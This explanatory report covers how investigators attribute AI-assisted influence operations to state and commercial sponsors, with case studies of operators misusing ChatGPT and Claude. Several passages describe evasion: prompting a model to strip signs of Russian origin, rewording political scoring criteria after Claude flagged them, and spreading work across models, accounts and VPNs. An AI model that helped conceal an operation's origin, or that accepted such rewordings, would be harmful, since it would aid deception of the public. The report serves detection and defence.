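# Attributing AI-assisted influence operations to state and commercial sponsors

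## What does it mean to attribute an influence operation?

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape public opinion or political outcomes while concealing who is behind it. Governments, political parties and companies run such operations, and some firms sell them as a service. They usually rely on social media accounts under invented names, websites posing as news outlets or research institutes and, in recent years, AI-generated text and pictures. Attribution means establishing who is responsible. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a study for two European research centres, one of them accredited by NATO, reserves the term for a methodical process in which investigators collect evidence, assess it and approve a finding for publication, as opposed to simply assigning blame.

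Suppose the energy ministry of a country called Norland wants voters in neighbouring Sudland to turn against a planned gas terminal. It pays a marketing firm in Norland's capital, where six employees set up two hundred social media accounts in the names of Sudlanders who do not exist. They also build a website for a "Sudland Coastal Institute", with a street address and a list of experts, and use the accounts to share its articles. The ministry is the sponsor, the body that orders or pays for the operation. The firm is a contractor, hired to run the operation for a client, and its employees are the operators, the people who carry it out. The institute is a front, an organisation presented to the public in place of the operators. The accounts are inauthentic accounts because they misrepresent who runs them. If the ministry had used its own press office, it would be both sponsor and operator,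 and there would be no contractor.

In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a Russian-origin operation in Latin America built around a "Social Research Center". According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the centre had local staff who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they were working for.

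### From the accounts to the order

An investigator in Sudland starts with some accounts and a website. To trace them to the ministry, the investigator must answer five questions: which accounts belong together, which country their operators work from, which organisation runs them, who pays, and which authority gave the order. The questions get harder in roughly that order, and answering one does not prove the answer to the next.

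Two hundred accounts that post the same sentences in the same minute are very probably run by the same person or team, who could be anywhere. Logins from Norland's capital suggest that the operators are in Norland, unless they rented servers there to give that impression. The logins don't show who employs them. A leaked staff list might tie them to the marketing firm, but the firm may have thirty clients. An invoice made out to the energy ministry shows who paid, but not whether the president's office ordered the operation or a department head did so on their own initiative.

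The idea of levels comes from the study of hacking. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the perpetrator who launched it, and to the adversary ultimately responsible. In his example, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas, which George has taken over from a keyboard in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned that the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble, but they did not discuss computers. Forensics may lead back to the machine in Greece, but they cannot show that George was typing, since somebody may have stolen his login. Even if investigators were certain it was George,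 they would still have to decide whether to blame China, the gang, the Russian state or nobody further up.

Lin argues that how far an investigator needs to go depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A platform that only wants to remove accounts can stop early, as Facebook (2018) did when it took down 32 pages and accounts that July and declined to say who ran them. Its investigators had found that a known Internet Research Agency account was an administrator of one of the pages. Facebook held the agency, a St Petersburg "troll farm", responsible for much of the abuse around the 2016 US election. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, considered the administrator link insufficient for attribution, because authentic political groups had also interacted with the agency's material and a different group could be copying methods that Facebook had helped to publicise.

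Even if Facebook had named the Internet Research Agency, the Russian state's role would have remained unclear. Stamos used a ten-step spectrum from the cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey. It runs from attacks a state actively stops ("state-prohibited") to attacks by people fully part of its government ("state-integrated"). Stamos put the Russian military intelligence officers who stole emails in 2016 at the "integrated" end. The Internet Research Agency was harder to place, and he reported that most observers put it somewhere between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered". Pamment and Smith think the distinction matters because the agency probably acted on the Russian government's behalf, but the government did not own it, which allowed President Putin to distance himself from it.

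### What "originating in China" claims

Careful investigators word their findings to match their evidence, but these distinctions are easily lost in headlines. "Originating in China" refers to where the operators work, while "run by the Chinese state" is a stronger claim about who employs or commands them, and it needs other evidence. A network that originates in China could belong to a police bureau, an advertising firm or a few patriotic students.

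OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that, in OpenAI's judgement, "likely originated in China". The people behind one cluster generated comments blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. This partly identifies the organisation and who paid it, although OpenAI named neither the company nor a province. The company's work for provincial governments also does not prove that one of them ordered these comments.

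The other cluster produced cartoons and comments against US tariffs. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, asking for risk assessments of protests and petitioners, and one of them called his accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI still "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". One of the cluster's X accounts had posted the same images of the Philippine president as an operation OpenAI had exposed in 2025, but OpenAI considered this overlap too little to link the cluster to that operation.

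Investigators commonly leave influence operations unattributed. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and left the other 65% unattributed. The sample is selective, so these shares are weak evidence about influence operations in general, but they show how often a well-resourced team does not name a sponsor. The EEAS uses the term "information manipulation set" for activity that presumably comes from one actor, whose identity may be unknown. It also grades the channels that carry such material by their connection to a state: official state channels, state-controlled outlets, state-linked channels that hide the connection, and state-aligned channels. For state-aligned channels, its analysts have no evidence of a direct link to a government, only a pattern of agreement with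 it.

### Three kinds of evidence, in three sets of hands

Pamment and Smith sort the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as login data, domain records, servers and file metadata. Behavioural evidence covers an operation's methods, timing, coordination and habits. Contextual evidence covers the narratives, the political circumstances and who stands to gain. In the Norland case, a login from the capital is technical evidence. If all two hundred accounts stop posting on Norland's public holidays, that is behavioural evidence. Norland's gas sales to Sudland are contextual evidence.

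What an investigator can see depends on where he or she works. Anyone can use open sources. Platforms and private intelligence companies hold proprietary data, and governments hold classified material. Set against the three kinds of evidence, this gives a grid, which later versions of the framework refine:

| | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Visible posting, sharing and following | Narratives, language, political setting, who benefits |
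| Platform-held | Data from the platform's internal systems, such as account creation records | The same, plus closed accounts and groups | The same, plus records of earlier removals |
| Classified | Intercepted signals, platform data obtained by warrant | The same, plus intercepts and human sources | The same, plus secret political assessments |

Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment of whether to publish an attribution, given risks such as a lawsuit or reprisals from the country named. This assessment does not help identify who ran the operation.

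The people who publish most about influence operations have the least access to technical evidence. Of the 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 repeated someone else's and ten added evidence to an outside attribution. Usually a platform had told the researchers its conclusion without showing them the technical data behind it. Governments are no more forthcoming. In the published Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, redactions cover 46% of the section on influence operations, a larger share than in the section on hacking.

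Researchers without login data fall back on context, and 83% of the 59 reports analysed narratives. This reliance is risky because context is the kind of evidence most likely to mislead. Asking who benefits helps to produce suspects, but a competent operator can make somebody else appear to benefit. Stamos thought it inappropriate for Facebook to comment publicly on states' political motives because the company lacked the intelligence sources and analysts to judge them. Behaviour is a better guide than context to which accounts belong together, although rivals can copy it. Technical traces can lead investigators to a country and sometimes to an organisation.

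Technical evidence usually doesn't show who ordered or paid for an influence operation. Pamment and Smith found that public relations and marketing companies were the largest group among the named culprits in a public database of platform removals, at 21%, while governments made up 7%. Many of the companies had presumably worked for a government, a party or a private client, but a platform's technical data can identify only the company. Confirming the client requires outside evidence, such as a financial trail or private messages.

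### What AI takes away and what it adds

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (30 May 2024) was the first public report by an AI developer on such operations. Over three months, the company had closed accounts belonging to five operations. Two came from Russia: Doppelganger, which researchers already knew about, and a new operation on Telegram that OpenAI named Bad Grammar. The others were Spamouflage, a long-running China-origin network that Meta had linked in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement; the International Union of Virtual Media, from Iran; and an operation run by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. The attributions differ in how specific they are. OpenAI attributed Bad Grammar only to a country, while for the STOIC operation it named the company but no client.

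The operators used the models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for accounts, translate and proofread text, and debug code. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that they mixed AI-generated and human material, and that AI did not solve their main problem, which was getting it in front of people in a credible way.

*The Breakout Scale*, which Nimmo had earlier published with Brookings, measures how far an operation spreads, not who is responsible for it. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform, a Category Two operation crosses either platforms or communities, and a Category Three operation crosses both. A Category Four operation gets into the mainstream media, and a Category Five operation is amplified by celebrities or politicians. A Category Six operation triggers a policy response or other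 concrete action, or includes a call for violence. None of the five operations of 2024 rose above Category Two. The Latin American operation of October 2026 was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, and the company did not identify the ultimate operators. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also objects that the scale fits operations that seek a mass audience but works poorly for those that do not need one.

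By 2025, AI tools were common in influence operations. EEAS analysts found them in one in four incidents that year. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, describes operators using AI to generate profile pictures, logos, video presenters and groups of related imitation news sites. Some operators also use a chatbot to write internal reports on their work.

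Language models weaken some old clues to who is behind an operation. Clumsy English used to hint at where a writer came from, but OpenAI noted in 2024 that the models let operators produce text with fewer errors than they could have managed themselves. Some operators now explicitly ask the models to hide their origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators promoting the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian.

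The disguise was incomplete. An article on the institute's website that OpenAI's models had not generated called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and a German or English writer would be unlikely to use it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still found poor grammar, broken text and stiff synthetic presenters across the operations they examined. Losing linguistic evidence may also matter less than it seems, because only 24% of the reports in Pamment and Smith's sample used linguistic analysis, and a slip of this kind points to the writer's native language, which is weaker evidence of a sponsor than a country and far weaker than an employer.

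Investigators now have a new source of evidence in AI developers. A social platform receives the finished post, but the developer can see the prompt behind it, often in the operator's own language. The people behind the data-centre comments wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for comments in the voices of Americans. They also had ChatGPT polish work reports that set out their objectives and their plans for avoiding detection on Facebook. Users in the tariff cluster specified that cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI's investigation started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a website, a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and a set of Telegram channels. OpenAI's models had played no part in making much of this material.

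Even so, OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to the institute, or to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented it. A developer may also see only part of an operation, because operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Some of the work may not be visible to any developer. OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer seeing how they are used.

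## What can AI developers learn from the accounts that use their models?

OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists the data the company collects from ChatGPT users, including names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction history, along with the prompts and files they supply. Each visit adds an IP address (the network address of the connection), the time, the country and the type of device, according to OpenAI (2025). Most online services hold similar records, but the prompts are unusual because operators have to describe a task to get useful work from a model.

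An AI developer may see an influence operation while the operators are still planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. A social media site usually sees it once its content is circulating, as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

### Script, working hours and VPNs

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small case with several of the usual clues to where operators are located. Users of a few ChatGPT accounts generated emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, in the name of a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. OpenAI suspected they were trying to recruit sources rather than sway opinion, but investigators use the same clues for both. The users prompted in Simplified Chinese, mostly during mainland Chinese business hours, and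 connected through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked in mainland China.

The script is the strongest evidence here. Hong Kong normally uses Traditional characters, so Simplified ones conflict with a Hong Kong cover story. The hours of activity add little, because mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines all keep the same time as Hong Kong. The VPNs add even less. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so anyone there needs a VPN to use them, even for ordinary work, and the VPN hides the user's real location from investigators. Even the script is better evidence of where someone went to school than of where they work now, since Singapore and many people who left the mainland years ago also use Simplified characters.

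The hours at which people write prompts may still be better evidence of where an operation is based than the hours at which its posts appear, because anyone can schedule a post but most people write prompts while they are at work. In June 2025 OpenAI described "Uncle Spam", a China-origin operation that posted on both sides of American political arguments. Meta had noticed in 2022 that the same group posted during the Chinese working day, when much of America was asleep. By 2025 its operators were asking ChatGPT which posting times would reach the most people. Automation removes the clue from prompts too, since their timestamps may show only when a script was running. Anthropic found an operator in Bangladesh whose program, named "fake_news_3.py", requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude.

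Operators often hide where they are connecting from, then reveal who they are in their conversations with the model. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian accounts used VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was. Anthropic tied each account to a named state propaganda body, using these disclosures, the institutions' branding in document footers and public sources that confirmed the individuals' roles. One of these bodies was a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad.

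Developers can sometimes identify an organisation from connection data alone if they have enough of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a different kind of abuse, in which AI laboratories used fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory with high confidence, using correlated IP addresses, request metadata and other infrastructure data, and in some cases corroboration from other companies. Those campaigns used Claude on a large scale, whereas an influence operator with one subscription leaves far less data to correlate.

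### Two invoices from Madrid

Payment and sign-up details are the data most likely to contain a person's name, but they are easy to falsify. The best public example comes from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that follows Russian operations in Africa. Its report *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices the project obtained. They were from April and May 2026, for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude at a little over €20 a month each. The billing address was a residential building on the Gran Vía in Madrid, where tourists rent apartments. The name on one OpenAI invoice belonged to a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, until January 2026.

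The investigators got no useful leads from the address or the name. But by searching for other accounts that used the two email addresses, they found Artur Tevosyan, whom they identify as the Central African Republic coordinator for Politology, a Russian influence network. This link also suggested why the embassy employee's name had been borrowed, since media outlets tied to Politology had run a smear campaign against that employee from March 2026.

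After All Eyes on Wagner shared its findings, OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. Outsiders could not have made that link. The users had mainly asked for translations and summaries of press coverage of the Central African Republic, and for help with open-source research. None of these requests is obviously covert, and without the invoices the accounts would have looked like those of an embassy, an aid agency or a mining company.

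### The operators' own paperwork

Many operators use the model for the office work that influence operations involve. They upload plans, ask it to improve the wording of reports to their superiors and have it translate instructions for colleagues. Developers can learn things from these documents that login records don't contain.

In an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" in June 2025, a network that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write comments for TikTok and X, as well as a performance review of the work. The review covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, which began with logging into each account to check that it was active. OpenAI found that the accounts it could observe behaved much as the review described. This match is good evidence that the ChatGPT users ran the accounts, because the document and the behaviour came from separate sources.

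The evidence on their employer was much weaker. One user wrote in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this. The network also produced an essay urging public security personnel to be self-disciplined, which read like something their own service had issued. The Propaganda Department belongs to the Communist Party, while public security means the police, so these hints point to different employers, though a contractor might have written for both.

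Developers can use the instructions that users receive from their superiors to help reconstruct an operation's hierarchy. OpenAI banned an account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote articles for African news sites, mostly with English prompts. The user occasionally pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian and attributed them to a manager. In another case, ChatGPT users in several countries were involved in a campaign to support Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI connected to a for-hire actor, asked for help following instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. A Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the person in Pakistan. OpenAI could therefore connect people in different places who did not share a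 language.

### The "cyber special operations" account

The richest set of such documents came from one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". This person used the model mainly to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the reports' term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts:

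- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, with complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts in the names of invented foreign residents
- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- spreading favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia

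ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. OpenAI still had a record of the request, so it knew in detail what someone intended to do before anything happened in public.

At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. It described a campaign that followed the earlier plan under five of its six headings and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

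OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts using it, starting in late October, on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork. The posts carried memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about the effects of American tariffs on Japanese farming. Many of the accounts were created in late October. In November, a variant of the hashtag appeared with the same meaning in more idiomatic Japanese. A YouTube channel created on 27 October posted copies of the same video, first with the original hashtag and later with the variant, which suggests that the same operators had corrected their own Japanese.

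The evidence that the user was involved in the operation is strong. The user described the themes about two weeks before the posts appeared, and then named a hashtag that hardly anyone had seen. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube channel's videos had more than four. An uninvolved person is unlikely to have known both the plan and the hashtag. The match doesn't show that the user commanded the operation, since a clerk who typed up the reports would also have known both.

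The link to Spamouflage came from a different prompt. The user wrote that "cyber special operations" teams had built a website publishing personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called the site a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The logo of revealscum.com was the same Chinese phrase. OpenAI had exposed that site in May 2024 as part of Spamouflage, the network that Meta had linked to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

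The phrase is distinctive enough to identify the website the user meant. It is less certain that the user's colleagues built it, because the site had been public for well over a year and anyone could have read the logo and claimed credit. Some support for the claim comes from an X account that posted the anti-Takaichi hashtag five times on 19 November 2025. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January that insulted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports named both as targets. The account's posts are public, so the connection between the hashtag and these targets doesn't depend on the user having told the truth.

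Many of the other claims are harder to assess. OpenAI found public activity that resembled some of them and nothing that could confirm others:

| Claim in the user's prompts | Evidence outside ChatGPT | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators spread a false obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America reported such a rumour from August 2023, and an X account calling itself his funeral committee posted an obituary that month | Who ran the account; the user could have known of the rumour from the news |
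| Operators opened Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts imitated the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Who created them |
| False complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | X was restricting the account on 29 November 2025 | Why X did so, which only X can know |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | None | Whether it happened |
| Some 300 people in the user's province worked on influence operations | None | The number, and whom it includes |

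OpenAI acknowledged that it could neither prove nor disprove all of this. It still judged from the available evidence that Chinese law enforcement was pursuing a large, well-resourced strategy, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staffing figure comes from the user's own reports. OpenAI published no login or payment data on the user, so outsiders cannot check the link to law enforcement. The phrase "an individual associated with" could describe an officer, a civilian employee or a contractor.

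News coverage was less cautious. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) attributed the individual's actions to an institution in its headline. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* said that a law enforcement agency had uploaded the reports, although it also noted that the evidence concerned a single account.

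### Matching a model's output to posts

OpenAI found the Takaichi posts from a description. When operators use the model to write posts, a developer can search more directly, for the exact words the model produced. If a long or unusual text appears on a social media account shortly after the model wrote it, the account very probably got it from that ChatGPT user, directly or through others. The developer has to check which came first, because an operator may also paste existing posts into a prompt. Several matches from one batch are strong evidence of a link, but a match on a three-word comment is almost no evidence.

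An operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food" shows the method and its limits. The ChatGPT accounts, at least some of which were probably in Russia, had links to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Users typically prompted in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of this text appeared on Rybar's website and branded accounts, which ties the users to Rybar fairly directly. The main user also generated batches of English comments, and OpenAI found exact copies of many of them on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar.

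One user asked OpenAI's model for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each posted by a different X account. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model had generated all the tweets at the same time from one prompt, OpenAI concluded that follower numbers explained the difference better than anything about the AI-generated text. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, though it covers only six accounts.

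The six matches establish that the texts had a common source, but not who controlled the accounts, and OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets had reached them. One team might have run all six accounts, or the user might have sent drafts to sympathetic bloggers or paid the owners of popular accounts to post them. The accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models had not written, which would fit any of these arrangements. On Telegram, four channels posted texts from another batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two, which made one author's work look like a conversation. In a third instance, three channels promoted an article by REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have linked to Rybar, with comments generated from one prompt.

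The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including a "network of amplifiers" and paid articles in French-language media. Other prompts covered plans for election interference in Africa, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. The list makes a commercial arrangement with the account owners more plausible, but it was a sales proposal. OpenAI also found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the plans.

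Developers can sometimes compare only the number of comments generated with the number posted, which is weaker evidence than matching each comment. In "Sneer Review", the network generated 220 comments for a TikTok video that smeared the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and the video displayed 199. OpenAI inferred that most of the visible comments were AI-generated, which the totals make likely. Operators may also alter a text before they publish it. In the Rudnev campaign, one published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but somebody had removed the long dashes, presumably to make it look less like a chatbot's work.

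A match between a model's output and a published post is most useful when the organisation behind the publishing account is already known. Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's output exactly. This and matches elsewhere helped Anthropic conclude with high confidence that four users were supplying Russian state media. The tweets in "Fish Food" appeared on accounts whose owners were unknown, so finding the tweets still left the owners to be identified.

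### One firm and one unknown affiliation

In June 2026, OpenAI described two China-origin clusters, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". They were similar in most technical respects, including their Simplified Chinese prompts, VPNs and work reports, but OpenAI identified a probable type of employer, a private firm with provincial government clients, only for "Data Center Bandwagon".

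The data-centre users behaved like an agency's social media team. They wanted code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and had ChatGPT extract usernames and arrange data for worksheets. Their report on Facebook discussed advertising and backup accounts. In a second assignment, unrelated to electricity prices, they asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, which the model refused to write, and posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to press a former Chinese police officer on YouTube to talk about America's "dark side". A company working through several orders would be expected to cover such a mix of subjects, but a government office could too. OpenAI did not say which document or remark suggested a private firm, so readers have to take that attribution on trust.

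The "cyber special operations" user also targeted Li. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because Li is so prominent that any group serving Beijing's priorities might target him.

In "Tech and Tariffs", the suggestive evidence was the users' vocabulary. They requested risk assessments on subjects including school bullying, traffic enforcement and crowd movements in Shanghai, and asked for a design for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out alerts. Chinese police use such language, but so would a software company bidding for a police contract or a research institute advising one. The users also wrote in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese for audiences abroad, which is a broad remit for a local police office. OpenAI, itself a target of posts by the wider network, went no further than describing the activity as "aligned with the interests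 of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, which identifies who benefits from the work but not who ordered it.

Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) describes the first group as users linked to "a Chinese government contractor" and the second as a group that OpenAI could not directly attribute. The first description is accurate but incomplete, and readers could easily assume from it that the government had commissioned the comments about data centres.

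### A radio station in Bangui

In September 2026 Anthropic made a much more specific attribution. It had removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, under the label GTG-04001 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's term for actors who abuse AI). The user produced content every day for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station on 98.9 FM, and coordinated this work with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS. The user supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that praised the Central African government and Russia and attacked France and the local opposition.

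The account also contained what amounted to the station's personnel files. Claude had drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user scored employees' articles against political criteria and asked which staff to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued scoring. The account also held forged communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and regularly updated files on opposition politicians. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have exposed them to action by the security forces, Claude refused and the user switched to anonymous sources.

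These records show that a foreigner was directing an ostensibly Central African newsroom, but they would not on their own have established who the foreigner was working for. Anthropic concluded that the user was the local media coordinator of Politology.

Politology, or Africa Politology, began as the influence branch of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. It employs political consultants, pollsters and media specialists, who call it "the Company" among themselves. They lobby officials, buy articles, run fake social media accounts and collect information from paid sources. The United States sanctioned it in January 2023 for acting on Prigozhin's behalf. Prigozhin died in a plane crash that August, and by the end of the year Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken control, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *A new chef in the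 kitchen* (2026).

That finding depends largely on a leak. An anonymous source sent 76 internal documents, totaling 1,431 pages, to the African news outlet The Continent, which shared them with other journalists. The journalists had outside experts examine the documents and checked them with European security sources. *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) adds a document from outside the leak, a set of questions and answers for a December 2023 meeting at which the SVR and the network's head were to arrange a hidden channel for money. The SVR's side wanted to know how to make the spending look normal to Russian regulators. Five days after the meeting, two companies signed a contract that served as the channel. The network had 98 agents in May 2024 and spent more than $7.3 million in the first nine months of that year.

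The attribution of GTG-04001 therefore relies on evidence from several sources. Anthropic could see the user's work for the radio station, and journalists supplied the evidence linking the station to the network. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) reports that Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, and the station also appears in Politology's leaked budget papers. Anthropic says that a tip from All Eyes on Wagner started its inquiry and that the group's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. The group had sent Anthropic the details of the Claude invoice from Madrid, so that was probably the tip, although neither has said so.

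The last link, from Politology to the SVR, is the furthest from anything in Claude's records. The original leak ends in November 2024, more than a year before the period Anthropic's report covers. But Layan and colleagues saw newer papers showing that the St Petersburg headquarters still had at least 52 staff in December 2025, and they report that an SVR officer remained in regular contact with the management. It is reasonable to think the SVR was still in charge. Anthropic's later description of the radio operation as "Russian state-directed" is well supported for the network, but no published document shows the SVR ordering a particular broadcast.

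### Boasting, and the work done elsewhere

Operators have reason to exaggerate both in reports to their superiors and in sales pitches to clients. In June 2025 OpenAI described a probably Chinese operation, "VAGue Focus", whose marketing material advertised machine learning, automated data collection and fake social media campaigns for recruiting intelligence sources. OpenAI identified nine X accounts and one web domain. In a Malaysian case, Anthropic found dashboards that showed engagement in the millions for one senior official's account, but the operators' own software had produced the figures and Anthropic could not verify them.

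Claims in such documents are more credible when they can be confirmed independently or when they are unflattering. A pitch for a pro-government campaign in the Philippines mentioned five TikTok channels, and OpenAI found all five. The "cyber special operations" user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received more than 300 shares or comments. Someone trying to impress a boss would not invent such low engagement, though the 50,000 may still be an exaggeration.

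A developer's records also cover only part of an operation. In Bangui, reused templates and standing instructions suggested to Anthropic that the user had done most of the planning before opening Claude. Once material leaves the chatbot, the developer has to rely on public posts, other companies' data and journalists to learn how it was used. Operators may also split their work across several models or accounts. The user who wrote for African news sites asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini, and the operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Routine requests may attract no attention, as All Eyes on Wagner observes of the translations and press summaries that Politology ordered.

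Sometimes the developer's model writes none of the published material. The anti-Takaichi posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's reports referred to locally run Chinese models. A search for ChatGPT's output would have missed the campaign. OpenAI learned of it because the user had asked ChatGPT to help with the plan and later to improve the writing in a report.

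## What can social platforms and outside researchers learn from the posting accounts?

The accounts in an influence operation leave both private and public records. Platforms such as Facebook and X keep private the IP address and device behind each login, the phone number or email address used to register and, if the account has bought advertising, the payment details. The public records include the date the account joined, its name and picture, the times of its posts and the links it shares.

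The private records are usually better at showing that accounts belong together. A "farmer" and a "student" who never interact in public may post from the same phone, which only the platform can see. An advertising payment may lead to a company. Operators can falsify private records too, as the Politology subscriber with the Madrid billing address did.

Public traces take more work, but they can expose an invented person or a repurposed page. In February 2026 OpenAI named the operation whose user, probably in Russia, wrote articles for African news sites "No Bell". The inquiry began with a lead from Meta, Facebook's owner. Some of the user's material appeared on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Facebook shows a page's earlier names, and one of them, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5". OpenAI inferred that the operators had acquired the page from an unrelated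 supplier. If so, its creation date and early posts are evidence about the supplier, not the operators.

Many of the articles carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. A law student in St Petersburg had used Godsin's photograph on a Russian networking site for lawyers, apparently in the 2010s, and may not have known that it was reused. Godsin therefore very probably does not exist, and whoever chose the picture may have been familiar with Russian websites.

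### How much overlap is too much?

Researchers without login data often look for accounts that behave too much alike. They need a null model, which is an estimate of how similarly independent accounts would behave.

Suppose 10,000 links are circulating, and two accounts each share 50 of them at random. Each of the first account's links has a 50 in 10,000 chance of also being shared by the second, so the expected overlap is 50 × 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.25 links. About 78% of such pairs would have no link in common. Ten links in common would be 40 times the expected number, and the probability of ten or more by chance is about one in 30 trillion.

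This is strong evidence that the accounts did not choose their links independently, but it does not help identify the sponsor. The calculation uses only accounts and links, so the result would be the same whether the accounts were run by a ministry's contractor, a political party's volunteers or a singer's fan club.

Smaller overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers compare so many pairs of accounts. A set of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million pairs. An overlap of three links is 12 times the expected number, but nearly 100,000 pairs would reach it by chance. An overlap of ten links would still be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

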